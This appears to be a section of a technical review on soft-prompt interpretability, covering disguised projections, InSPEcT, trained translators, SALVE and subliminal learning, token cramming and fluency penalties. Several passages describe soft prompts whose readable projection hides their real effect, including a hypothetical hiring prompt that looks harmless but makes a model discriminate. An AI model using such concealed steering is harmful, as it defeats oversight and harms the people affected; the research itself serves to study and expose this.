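Khashabi and colleagues chose the text in advance. They tuned a soft prompt p to solve a task while keeping it close to an irrelevant target text t, by minimising

ℓ(p) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L.

Here ℓ(p) is the usual prompt-tuning loss, E(t) is the matrix of the target's token embeddings and L is the number of tokens. The weight γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the prompt towards the target. At γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, and the main experiments used γ = 0.01.

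The 62 targets were 32 instructions for other tasks, such as drawing a conclusion from two facts, and 30 random passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The frozen model was GPT-2 Large. Every search, including the unconstrained ones used for comparison, started from its target's embeddings.

The table gives percentages averaged over the targets and three runs. The last column is an F1 score for word overlap between the projected prompt and the target, where 100 is a perfect match.

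| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, tied to a target | Match with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (opinion or fact) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (kind of answer a question needs) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The relative loss of accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.3%. A match of 94% generally means that one word is wrong. One soft prompt that projected exactly to a line of C++ code sorted film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy, about the average for unconstrained prompts.

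When a projected word differed from the target, it was sometimes related to the task. In one SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the task's labels. One AG News prompt gained the word "Category", but another gained "Messi". Someone who didn't already know the task could not tell which words mattered.

Projecting to a true description of the task did not help either. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five descriptions for each task and repeated the experiment. The relative loss averaged 1.6% for the true descriptions and 1.4% for the irrelevant texts, and the average accuracies were nearly equal, at 81.1% and 80.7%.

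Very short prompts were harder to disguise. The match fell below 60% with four tokens but was nearly perfect with 14 or more. Disguising the prompt reduced performance less in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Why one text can stand for many prompts

Infinitely many vectors project to the same token. Khashabi and colleagues use the dot product to find the nearest token, so multiplying a vector by any positive number leaves its token unchanged, and the vectors that project to a given token can be arbitrarily long.

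In the three-token example, two vectors that project to the same token can suit opposite tasks. Suppose one task's score is 4xy and another's is −4xy. The vectors (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4) both project to A, but (1, 0.4) scores 1.6 on the first task and −1.6 on the second, while (1, −0.4) does the reverse.

The size of the regions matters because the model can respond differently to vectors in the same region. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the prompt enters before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. The results for larger models fit this explanation, but the larger GPT-2 models also have wider vectors, so a prompt has more numbers that can vary.

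These prompts were built to mislead, so they don't show how often ordinary tuning produces a misleading projection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, studied soft prompts tuned without any target text on six models. In every model, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one, so projecting such a prompt mostly gives back the tokens it started from. This was true even though the vectors in five of the six models had turned far from their starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

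Khashabi and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this. A company might sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and publish its harmless-looking projection as an explanation, while the vectors make the model discriminate against a minority. A search for readable prompts can go wrong in a similar way if it scores the soft vectors on the task but scores their projection only on readability. The highest-scoring result may then be fluent text unrelated to the task. PEZ avoids this by scoring the projected tokens on the task.

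The experiments rule out translating a soft prompt by looking up each vector separately in a fixed table, but they don't prove that a faithful description is impossible. Khashabi and colleagues left open whether another method would work or whether soft prompts can't be explained in words at all.

### Letting the model describe the vectors

The frozen model responds to a soft prompt as a whole, so it may be a better interpreter than the embedding table. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, tested this idea on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a method called InSPEcT:

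1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that describes several other classification tasks and their labels, followed by a row of placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the transplanted activations as another task description, it should write that description out. For one sentiment prompt, Llama 2 wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with reference descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

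The descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training, and longer prompts also gave better descriptions. A model could produce "sentiment" without using the vectors, because the task is so common, but that would not explain the improvement during training.

InSPEcT can also reveal when a model relies on misleading patterns in its training data. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI are associated with one label only because of how people wrote the examples. Ramati and colleagues tuned ten soft prompts on SNLI and prompted the model to describe the features it was using. Words of this kind appeared more often in the descriptions once training began, whereas common words and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer. The model tended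 to predict a label too often when a description contained a word associated with that label, but the average bias was about zero when the description contained none of these words.

This is a correlation, because Ramati and colleagues did not change a description and measure the effect on the model. They also say the descriptions cannot replace the soft prompts, because the descriptions don't necessarily make the model answer with the right labels.

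Choosing the layers is difficult in practice. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible pairs of layers and that most of them produce nonsense. They picked a pair by comparing its output with known descriptions on training tasks. On new synthetic classification tasks, even that pair recovered none of the class labels.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model specifically to translate soft prompts. They tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 539 language tasks and paired it with the task's written instructions. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to produce the instructions from the vectors. To test this translator on other tasks, they generated ten translations of each soft prompt, kept the one that worked best on training examples and gave it to the original model in place of the vectors.

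The score was the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and their translations 0.22, which is the 32% mentioned earlier. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13% of the soft prompts' score. But the written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a perfect translation into such instructions would lose most of the soft prompt's performance. A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the original instructions. The soft prompts may score higher partly because they learned the expected wording of the answers, which increases the overlap.

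Some translations were fluent but wrong. For SST-5, the translator wrote instructions for sorting messages into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. For AG News, it named the four real topics but added "entertainment" and "health". Its training texts only stated what each task was, so the translator learned to do only that. It could not report a shortcut of the kind InSPEcT found in the SNLI prompts.

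A good description may also contain little information from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control for this. The researchers had a model describe the objects in each training picture with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the answers into one written instruction. Used alone, the instruction scored 12.5 mAP, compared with 14.7 for the soft prompts. When they repeated the procedure without the soft prompt, the resulting instruction scored 12.2. The model could see the pictures both times, and they seem to have supplied nearly all the useful information. The difference of 0.3 is too small to interpret because the scores come from single runs. InSPEcT and the translator avoid this problem because they receive the vectors but no examples from the task.

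### Searching for a description that fits the data

Another way to check a description is to use it as a prompt and measure how well it explains the data the soft prompt was tuned on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) builds this check into a method called SALVE and applies it to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that does not visibly contain it. In the main experiment, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, such as cats. The model then continued sequences of numbers, and these sequences were the data.

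SALVE first tunes a soft prompt of 128 vectors, in place of the system prompt, to make the number sequences as probable as possible. The researchers then ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The answers are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best texts so far. It uses each of the 64 resulting texts as the system prompt, measures the loss on 256 number sequences and keeps the four texts with the lowest loss.

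The table compares methods on four animals with five runs each. A lower loss means a better fit to number sequences outside the training set. The last column shows how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

| System prompt | Loss | Prompts naming the animal | Model prefers the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.410 | not applicable | 98% |
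| None | 0.523 | not applicable | 4% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |

LARGO also has the model put a soft prompt into words, but it uses the text to start a new round of tuning instead of searching over sentences. GBDA uses a relaxation to tune token probabilities. Its gibberish prompts closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the original, not far behind SALVE's 76%, but they barely changed the model's preference, so a text can fit the data fairly well without revealing or reproducing the trait behind it.

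Sampling an equal number of complete answers and keeping the best one also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the sentence-by-sentence search was not essential here. But the search reached a lower loss, and it gave more interpretable prompts in harder settings.

Translation is easier in this experiment because the data came from a model prompted with an actual text. Hu and colleagues prove that, on average over all the data the prompted model could generate, no other system prompt has a lower loss than the original and, under mild assumptions, none has an equal loss. When they instead gave the model its preference by adding a learned vector to its activations, there was no original text to recover, and SALVE named the animal much less reliably. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a text that named the animal, but the final text did not name it.

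SALVE's final text is therefore as much an explanation of the data as a translation of the vectors. It can also contain invented details. For example, in a test on data selected to make models flatter their users, one recovered prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a mention of carbohydrates.

### A distilled soft prompt compared with written instructions

Zhang and colleagues studied a soft prompt that was not derived from a text prompt. The teacher was a version of gpt-oss-20b that other researchers had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. Zhang's team collected the teacher's answers, kept the correct ones and tuned 256 vectors to make the frozen student likely to produce them.

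This soft prompt was tuned to imitate a teacher, not to maximise a reward. The teacher was trained with rewards, and a checker selected its answers, but the tuning used only the probability of known text. Soft prompts tuned directly on a reward might behave differently. The best prompt tuned by imitation raised the student's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the teacher's 90.2%.

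To find out what one of these prompts did, Zhang and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities at every position in 200 answers that the teacher had written. The divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical, averaged 0.225 for the student alone and 0.030 with the soft prompt, so the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap.

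The soft prompt made the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". Like the teacher, the prompted student tended to question a result before moving on. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the soft prompt with written instructions describing that behaviour.

| Change to the frozen student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Tuned soft prompt | 86.8% |
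| The same vectors before tuning | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction, adding a second method and unusual cases | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| Higher reasoning-effort setting | 0.0% |

Instructing the model to check its work did about as well as using the untuned vectors. So a sentence can describe the soft prompt's main effect, but giving the model that sentence reproduces almost none of it.

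Zhang and colleagues also traced how the vectors act by hiding them from some tokens. The soft prompt kept 80% of its benefit when only the answer tokens could use it, and 33% when only the tokens of the system message and question could. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two routes overlap. When the researchers replaced what each answer token took from the vectors at one layer with the average across all answer tokens, the 80% fell to 28%. Different parts of the answer therefore use different information from the prompt. This does not by itself explain why the instructions failed, because a model can also use a written instruction throughout its answer.

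The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". Zhang and colleagues tested one soft prompt and three handwritten instructions, without searching for better instructions the way SALVE does. They also report no accuracy for the instructions, and the divergence measures how closely the student matches the teacher's wording, not how many problems it solves. A text found by search would probably close more than 2% of the gap, but it would have to close far more to approach the vectors.

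## Why do the best soft prompts lie away from real text?

There are three possible explanations, which could all be true. Almost all of the space the optimiser can search lies away from token embeddings, and the score does not reward staying near them. A free vector can also carry far more information than a token. Finally, free vectors may put a model into internal states that no text produces.

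### Leaving a token is easy

Gradient ascent stops at a token's embedding only if the score has no slope there in any direction. For a five-token prompt in GPT-2 Large, 6,400 slopes would all have to be zero at once, which would be a coincidence. Even at the best token, the slopes are usually not all zero. In the three-token example, the first step away from C, the best token, nearly doubled the score. Ordinary prompt tuning has no term that pulls the vectors back toward real tokens, so Khashabi and colleagues had to add one to keep their prompts close to a chosen text.

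Tuning can move a soft prompt away from real token embeddings even when this cannot improve its score. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes soft prompts that start from random token embeddings and are trained to imitate a model's output under a hidden text prompt. With more sample documents, the soft prompt's output distribution converged to the text prompt's. As in the SALVE experiments, no prompt can fit that output better on average than the original text. But any other vectors with the same effect score equally well, so the training objective does not favour the text's own embeddings.

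This explains why tuned vectors do not coincide with tokens, but not how far from them they end up. The distance depends partly on the vectors' starting values and the learning rate. Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, tuned 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B to answer questions about short passages. They drew the starting values from several distributions, including a narrow one around zero and one with the same mean and covariance as the token embeddings. Some combinations of starting values and learning rate left the tuned vectors far from the token embeddings, and others did not.

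The final quality was the same wherever the vectors ended up, although tuning took longer in distant regions. In this experiment, then, distance from the tokens brought no advantage. (Sedov and colleagues judged the positions from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances in a space of thousands of dimensions.)

Earlier measurements disagree about how closely soft prompts relate to nearby tokens. In 2021, Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens closest to a tuned vector usually had related meanings, unlike those closest to a random vector. Vectors that started as class labels often still had those labels among their closest tokens after tuning. Labels also appeared near vectors that started with random values, so tuning sometimes moves vectors towards relevant words. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft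 prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They warn that reading a soft prompt as text may therefore be misleading.

Part of the difficulty is that the nearest token can be far away. In the soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues measured, most vectors were still nearest to the token they started from, but in five of six models the median angle between a vector and that token was 70 to 76 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a vector can turn that far and still be closer to its starting token than to any other.

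The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which four vectors make Google's Gemma 3 4B give concise answers. Their nearest tokens included "London" and the Korean for "became", all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. By chance alone, a random direction in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional embedding space would have roughly that similarity with the closest of 262,000 random vectors, one for each token in Gemma's vocabulary. Real embeddings are not random, so the comparison is rough, but there is little reason to think that "London" reveals anything about the prompt.

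### How much can a model read from one vector?

Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so five tokens carry at most about 78 bits. Five soft vectors for GPT-2 Large contain 6,400 numbers, which take up 102,400 bits at 16 bits each, about 1,300 times as much. If a soft prompt uses more than 78 bits, the extra information must be in the differences between its vectors and token embeddings, so no text of the same length can match it exactly.

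Storage space is only an upper limit, because the model may not use most of what the numbers encode. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a transformer can in principle make full use of a free vector. They constructed one in which a single vector can select any output sequence of a given length, whereas a single token can select at most one sequence per token in the vocabulary. But they chose that network's weights by hand. In LLaMA-7B, a trained model, prompting with each of the 32,000 tokens in turn gave 24,426 different completions. A non-exhaustive search over single vectors found 46,812 different ten-token completions.

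Token cramming gives a better estimate. A researcher tunes one vector until a frozen model reproduces a chosen passage from it. Earlier work had fitted 1,568 tokens into a single vector for Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored each prediction with the correct preceding tokens in place. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this scoring overstates how well the model reproduces the passage. When Llama had to continue from its own output, average accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40%, because an error near the start caused errors in everything after it.

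Their own method begins with the first token of the passage and adds one token at a time. At each stage, it tunes the vector from the previous stage until the model reproduces all the tokens so far without a mistake. It stops when tuning can't achieve this within a fixed number of steps.

The model could have guessed much of the text without the vector, so the length of the passage overstates how much the vector contains. Tarasov and colleagues therefore also measure the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector lowers the model's total prediction error on the passage. The table gives averages for passages from a collection of books. Its last column divides the gain by the vector's size at 16 bits per number.

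| Frozen model | Tokens reproduced | Information gain (bits) | Size of the vector (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,438 | 4,391 | 65,536 | 6.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 430 | 1,639 | 32,768 | 5.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 335 | 1,208 | 32,768 | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 214 | 783 | 40,960 | 1.9% |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits. The crammed vector conveyed about 260 times as much. At Pythia's 5%, five GPT-2 vectors would convey about 5,000 bits, compared with 78 for five tokens. This is a guess, because five vectors may not convey five times as much as one.

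The figures probably understate how much text the models can recover from a vector. When Tarasov and colleagues optimised the vector through a smaller set of coordinates, the gain for the same frozen SmolLM2 model rose from 1,208 to 3,271 bits. They also found that different learning rates led from the same starting vector to equally good solutions that were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other, so a frozen model can evidently recover the same passage from very different vectors.

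A soft prompt for an ordinary task may need much less capacity than this. On mathematics with gpt-oss-20b, Zhang and colleagues recovered 51% of the teacher's improvement with two vectors, 74% with eight and 90% with 32. Using 256 vectors added only three percentage points, and 512 did worse than 256. But even two vectors contain 5,760 numbers, while two tokens from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 carry about 35 bits.

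### Steering a network that predicts coin flips

Nobody knows the true probabilities of text, so it is hard to tell how good a language model's predictions could be. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) by using coin flips, for which one can calculate the best possible prediction.

They trained two small networks to predict the next flip in sequences of 100. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the network had to estimate it from the flips so far. One network was a Transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step. They then froze the weights and searched for a six-position prefix that would adapt each network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the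 time.

They compared four kinds of prefix.

| Prefix | What each position may contain | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens | Heads or tails (all 64 sequences tested) | none |
| Simplex | A mixture of heads and tails with weights that sum to 1 | 6 |
| Real-valued | Any two numbers in place of the codes for heads and tails | 12 |
| Soft prompt | Any vector of 128 numbers in the embedding space | 768 |

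The first layer converts the two numbers that represent a flip into a 128-dimensional vector. The simplex and real-valued prefixes go through this conversion, so they can reach only a two-dimensional slice of the embedding space. A soft prompt skips the conversion and can use all 128 dimensions.

Genewein and colleagues measured regret, the total over all flips of how much worse the network's predictions are than those of someone who knows the coin's bias. They tuned on sequences of 50 flips and tested on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips. For both networks, only the soft prompts reached optimal prediction, and even the best of the 64 real sequences fell short. The soft prompts did only slightly worse beyond 50 flips.

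The paper plots the networks' regret but does not give the values in the text. Regret can, however, be calculated for the ideal predictor that such networks approximate. After h heads in n flips of an unknown coin, this predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows its average regret over 50 flips, in bits. The last column is for a second task, in which each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both types of coin equally likely.

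| Ideal predictor | One coin (20% heads) | Two-coin mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random coins, no prefix | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trained on random coins, best six-flip prefix | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Designed for the target task | 0 | 1.0 |

The best six-flip prefix for the single coin has one head and five tails. After it, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 2/8, or 25%, which is close to the true 20%. But six flips are weak evidence, so the prediction shifts easily. If the next three flips are all heads, it jumps to 5/11, or 45%. More real flips would solve this. After 20 heads and 80 tails, the predictor would give heads a probability of 20.6%, and its regret over the next 50 flips would be below 0.1 bits.

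In theory, therefore, a long enough prefix of real tokens can also produce the right behaviour for a single coin. The soft prompt did this with six positions, presumably by putting the network into a state similar to the one that follows many flips. Plots of the activations show that the real-valued and soft prefixes took the Transformer outside its usual range of states, yet its predictions afterwards remained stable.

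The two-coin mixture shows a limit of prompting with real flips. The ideal predictor for this task needs only a few flips to identify the coin, and its one bit of regret comes from the initial uncertainty about which coin it is. A network trained on random coins instead starts with a belief spread over every probability from 0 to 1. As flips arrive, that belief narrows around a single value, and provably no sequence of real flips can split this peak into two. Every six-flip prefix makes the ideal predictor for random coins do worse on the two-coin task than no prefix at all.

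The proof does not cover soft vectors, because they are not flips. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the trained networks on the mixture but did not reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Changing the weights did reach it, either by retraining the whole network or, on the Transformer, by using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights.

Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks with random, untrained weights. With a soft prompt, the untrained Transformer came close to optimal predictions on both random coins and the two-coin mixture, but its predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. No other kind of prefix had much effect on it, and soft prompts did little for the untrained LSTM. Because the Transformer was untrained, the soft prompt must have used computations that its random weights happened to perform.

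These networks have two tokens and 128 embedding dimensions, whereas a language model like GPT-2 Large has far more tokens than dimensions. Weighted sums of GPT-2's token embeddings can produce practically any vector, so real-valued prefixes might do as well as soft prompts in GPT-2. Genewein and colleagues do expect soft prompts to beat discrete ones in large models when there are enough examples to tune on.

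### Activations that text does not produce

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tested whether a soft prompt also causes unusual states in a language model. It used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the activations that ordinary text causes. If an autoencoder rebuilds an activation badly, the activation is probably unlike those it learned from. For the four vectors tuned to make Gemma concise, the error at layer 17, in the middle of the network, was about 50 times as high as for a random string of real tokens.

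But the soft prompt also worked without these unusual activations. In a second version, the vectors filled the blank in phrases such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." during tuning. This version closed 99% of the gap between the model's normal output and its output under the written instruction "Be concise.", compared with 97% for the first version. Its errors also fell back towards the level of real tokens.

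The result was different when the target behaviour, a dramatic literary style, came from adding a vector to the model's activations rather than from a text. The ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the gap, with an error of 0.209 at layer 17, while the one inside a phrase closed 66%, with an error of 0.053. Staying close to text did not reduce the share of the gap closed where a short instruction described the behaviour, but reduced it by ten percentage points where none did. The blog post covers only three behaviours in one model, so this pattern needs more testing.

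Ordinary prompts also produce different activations from one another, so unusual activations do not prove that a prompt exploits a flaw. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared written instructions with worked examples on text classification. The examples made the categories easier to separate in the early and middle layers, while the instructions had little effect there. Both kinds of prompt could still reach similar accuracy.

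### An exploit or a compact form of fine-tuning?

Bailey and colleagues call soft prompting a possible "bug" because nobody can currently read the vectors, which could therefore be used to manipulate a deployed model. Nordby accepts that soft prompts may exploit a model adversarially and treats this as their purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model could be made to do should use every available means of controlling it.

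The cramming experiments support this view. Tarasov and colleagues put crammed vectors in front of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell, even though the original passage was still in the input. When the models had to write their answers, they failed almost completely. Blocking the vector's effect in the early layers restored their abilities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a vector can reproduce a passage perfectly through "brittle steering", without encoding a meaning that the model can use for anything else.

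Zhang and colleagues instead treat a soft prompt as a place to store what a model would otherwise learn by changing its weights. They made 23 comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming or multi-step tasks. In 22 of them, adding a soft prompt to the earlier model recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They chose many of the prompts by their scores on the test benchmarks, which inflates the results somewhat. On mathematics with gpt-oss-20b, a soft prompt recovered 96.1% of the improvement, and a LoRA adapter with about 10% more parameters recovered 95.7%.

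Zhang and colleagues also joined four soft prompts that they had tuned separately for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. The combination raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score in the four areas from 50.4 to 67.8. On six benchmarks from other areas, the average rose from 50.3 to 56.6. This suggests that the prompts are not brittle tricks, which would be more likely to interfere with one another. However, during tuning they had put random text in front of half the examples to prepare each prompt to work alongside others, and in a comparison this raised the combined score from 64.5 to 66.6.

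If soft prompting is a form of fine-tuning, it is a restricted one. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the input. For a prompt of one vector, Petrov and colleagues show that a layer's output at any later position changes from t to

(1 − a)t + av,

where a is the share of attention that goes to the prompt and v is a vector that depends only on the prompt. The prompt can therefore shift the output in one fixed direction, but it cannot change how the remaining attention is divided among the other words. Later layers receive the shifted output, so their attention can still change indirectly.

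Petrov and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining all the weights taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not, even though it adds free vectors at every layer and is thus more powerful than a soft prompt. They conclude that such methods can bring out and combine skills from training but cannot teach an entirely new one. The trained coin predictors fit this description, since their training had covered the single coin but not a belief split between two. The untrained Transformer fits less well, because it had no skills to bring out.

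*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* argues that soft vectors behave like prompts, not like changed weights. On object detection, one to three vectors matched the best LoRA adapter, which had 174.6 million parameters, but the adapter also lowered the model's accuracy on general questions about images by 35%. The soft prompt's accuracy loss was zero because removing it restores the original model. This comparison favours the soft prompt, since a LoRA adapter can also be detached, and Zhang and colleagues note that a soft prompt may change unrelated behaviour while attached. In a robotics test, a soft prompt disrupted a task that the frozen model already did well, while LoRA improved performance on it.

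The coin experiment shows that a prompt can exploit responses that training never shaped and still improve predictions. The networks had only ever received heads and tails, so their reaction to the soft vectors was a by-product of learning something else. Yet the predictions improved on fresh flips of the actual coin, and a predictor can lower its average regret only by giving better probabilities. For the image prompts that failed in Stable Diffusion, a better CLIP score did not guarantee a real improvement, because CLIP itself had to process the unfamiliar vectors to produce the score. The crammed vectors' perfect scores were genuine, but they covered only a single passage, so the tuning did not account for the damage to everything else.

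## What does forcing a prompt to be real or fluent text gain and cost?

Restricting a prompt to real tokens lets an engineer use it in any model, but it usually lowers the score and still produces gibberish. To get a readable prompt, researchers also require the tokens to form probable text, which may lower the score further.

A fluent prompt may score lower than gibberish because no fluent text works as well, or because the search failed to find fluent text that does. Only the first is a limit of fluent text itself, and several of the experiments below point to the second.

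### Adding a fluency penalty

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, built FluentPrompt on projected gradient. The method minimises the loss

F(P) = −(1 − λ) log p(y | P, x) − λ log p(P),

where y is the right label for the text x, p(P) is the probability that GPT-2 Large gives the prompt P as a piece of text, and λ is the weight of the fluency penalty. Each step is

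P ← Proj_E[P − η∇F(P) + √(2ηβ) z].

Here z is random noise, and β shrinks from 1 to 0.0001 over the run. Combining gradient steps with shrinking noise is called Langevin dynamics. The noise gave the prompts a more varied vocabulary and changed their average accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.5 points, depending on the task.

The penalty has a usable gradient because of how GPT-2 scores possible next tokens. It computes a vector from the preceding tokens and multiplies it by each row of the embedding matrix. FluentPrompt uses the prompt's own vector as one of these rows, so log p(P) changes smoothly as the vector moves. The formula leaves out the probability of the first token, so it doesn't penalize an unlikely first word.

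The table shows results for ten-token prompts. Shi and colleagues report the average logarithm of the perplexity, converted here to ordinary perplexity.

| Task | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.003 | Perplexity, λ = 0 | Perplexity, λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.6% | 88.9% | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 75.3% | 86.4% | 1,700,000 | 34,000 |
| AG News (news topics) | 74.6% | 76.4% | 3,400,000 | 25,000 |

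The penalty made the prompts far more probable and slightly more accurate. The large gain on Amazon is doubtful, because 75.3% is below the 75.8% that GPT-2 scored with no prompt, and Wen and colleagues later got at least 87.4% using projected gradient without a penalty. The best of the five penalty weights, 0.003, was also the smallest, so a stronger penalty did not help accuracy.

These prompts were still not fluent, since a perplexity of 19,000 is only somewhat better than the 50,257 of uniform guessing. The results show that a weak penalty can improve a search, but they give little evidence about the downsides of requiring readable text.

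Some five-token prompts had low perplexity and scored only 0.1 percentage points below gibberish prompts. On film reviews, `Kubrick, "The Shining` scored 87.5% with a perplexity of 13, while a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million scored 87.6%. On news topics, "Synopsis" followed by "The story is" scored 69.2%, compared with 69.3% for gibberish.

But a readable prompt can work for a reason that its meaning does not reveal. None of the examples tells the model to classify anything, and Shi and colleagues suggest that some of them work by correcting a bias. A language model may favour one label word whatever the review says, and a prompt such as "disappointing", which scored 84.4%, can shift probability back towards the negative label. To test this, they replaced the review with the neutral sentence "This is a movie review" and measured how evenly the model divided its probability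 between the labels. The split was more even with effective prompts than with human-written prompts or no prompt. They then searched, without labelled examples, for prompts that balanced the labels and suited the subject. These prompts beat a strong baseline by an average of 7 points.

### How a search games perplexity

Patel and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to RLPrompt. They used DistilGPT-2 to classify the film reviews in SST-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL to measure each prompt's perplexity.

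| Weight on perplexity | Weight on accuracy | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 15 tokens | Five-token example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81% | 78% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 0.01 | 1 | 71% | 69% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

With the penalty, the prompts contained more common English words, many of them about computing, but still had no apparent connection to film reviews. In the 15-token prompts, the policy lowered perplexity by repeating words. With a weight of 0.01, it repeated "Site", then "Manager", then "State". When only perplexity counted, it wrote "Options" and then "Info" many times.

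Repetition lowers the penalty because a language model that has just read the same word several times gives it a high probability of appearing again. Suppose the first word of a 15-token prompt has a negative log-probability of 10, its first repetition has one of 5, and each further repetition has a probability of 90%. The total negative log-probability is about 16.4, and the perplexity is e^(16.4/15), or about 3. A real 15-token sentence with a perplexity of 22, GPT-2 Large's average on Wikipedia text, would have a total of about 46. The repeated word would therefore receive a much smaller penalty than the sentence.

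FluentPrompt also reached low perplexity with part of a web address, "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero", which was one of its news prompts. The prompt's perplexity was 2.4, the lowest of any example Shi and colleagues list, evidently because GPT-2 had learned how such addresses continue. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, and fixed strings and repeated words are more predictable than instructions.

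At each level of constraint, a search settles on the highest-scoring allowed prompt it can find, and most allowed prompts fail the next, stricter requirement. A search over real tokens has almost no chance of finding fluent text by luck, because very few token sequences are as predictable as ordinary text. Requiring fluency does not ensure that a prompt describes its task either, because most fluent texts have nothing to do with sorting film reviews.

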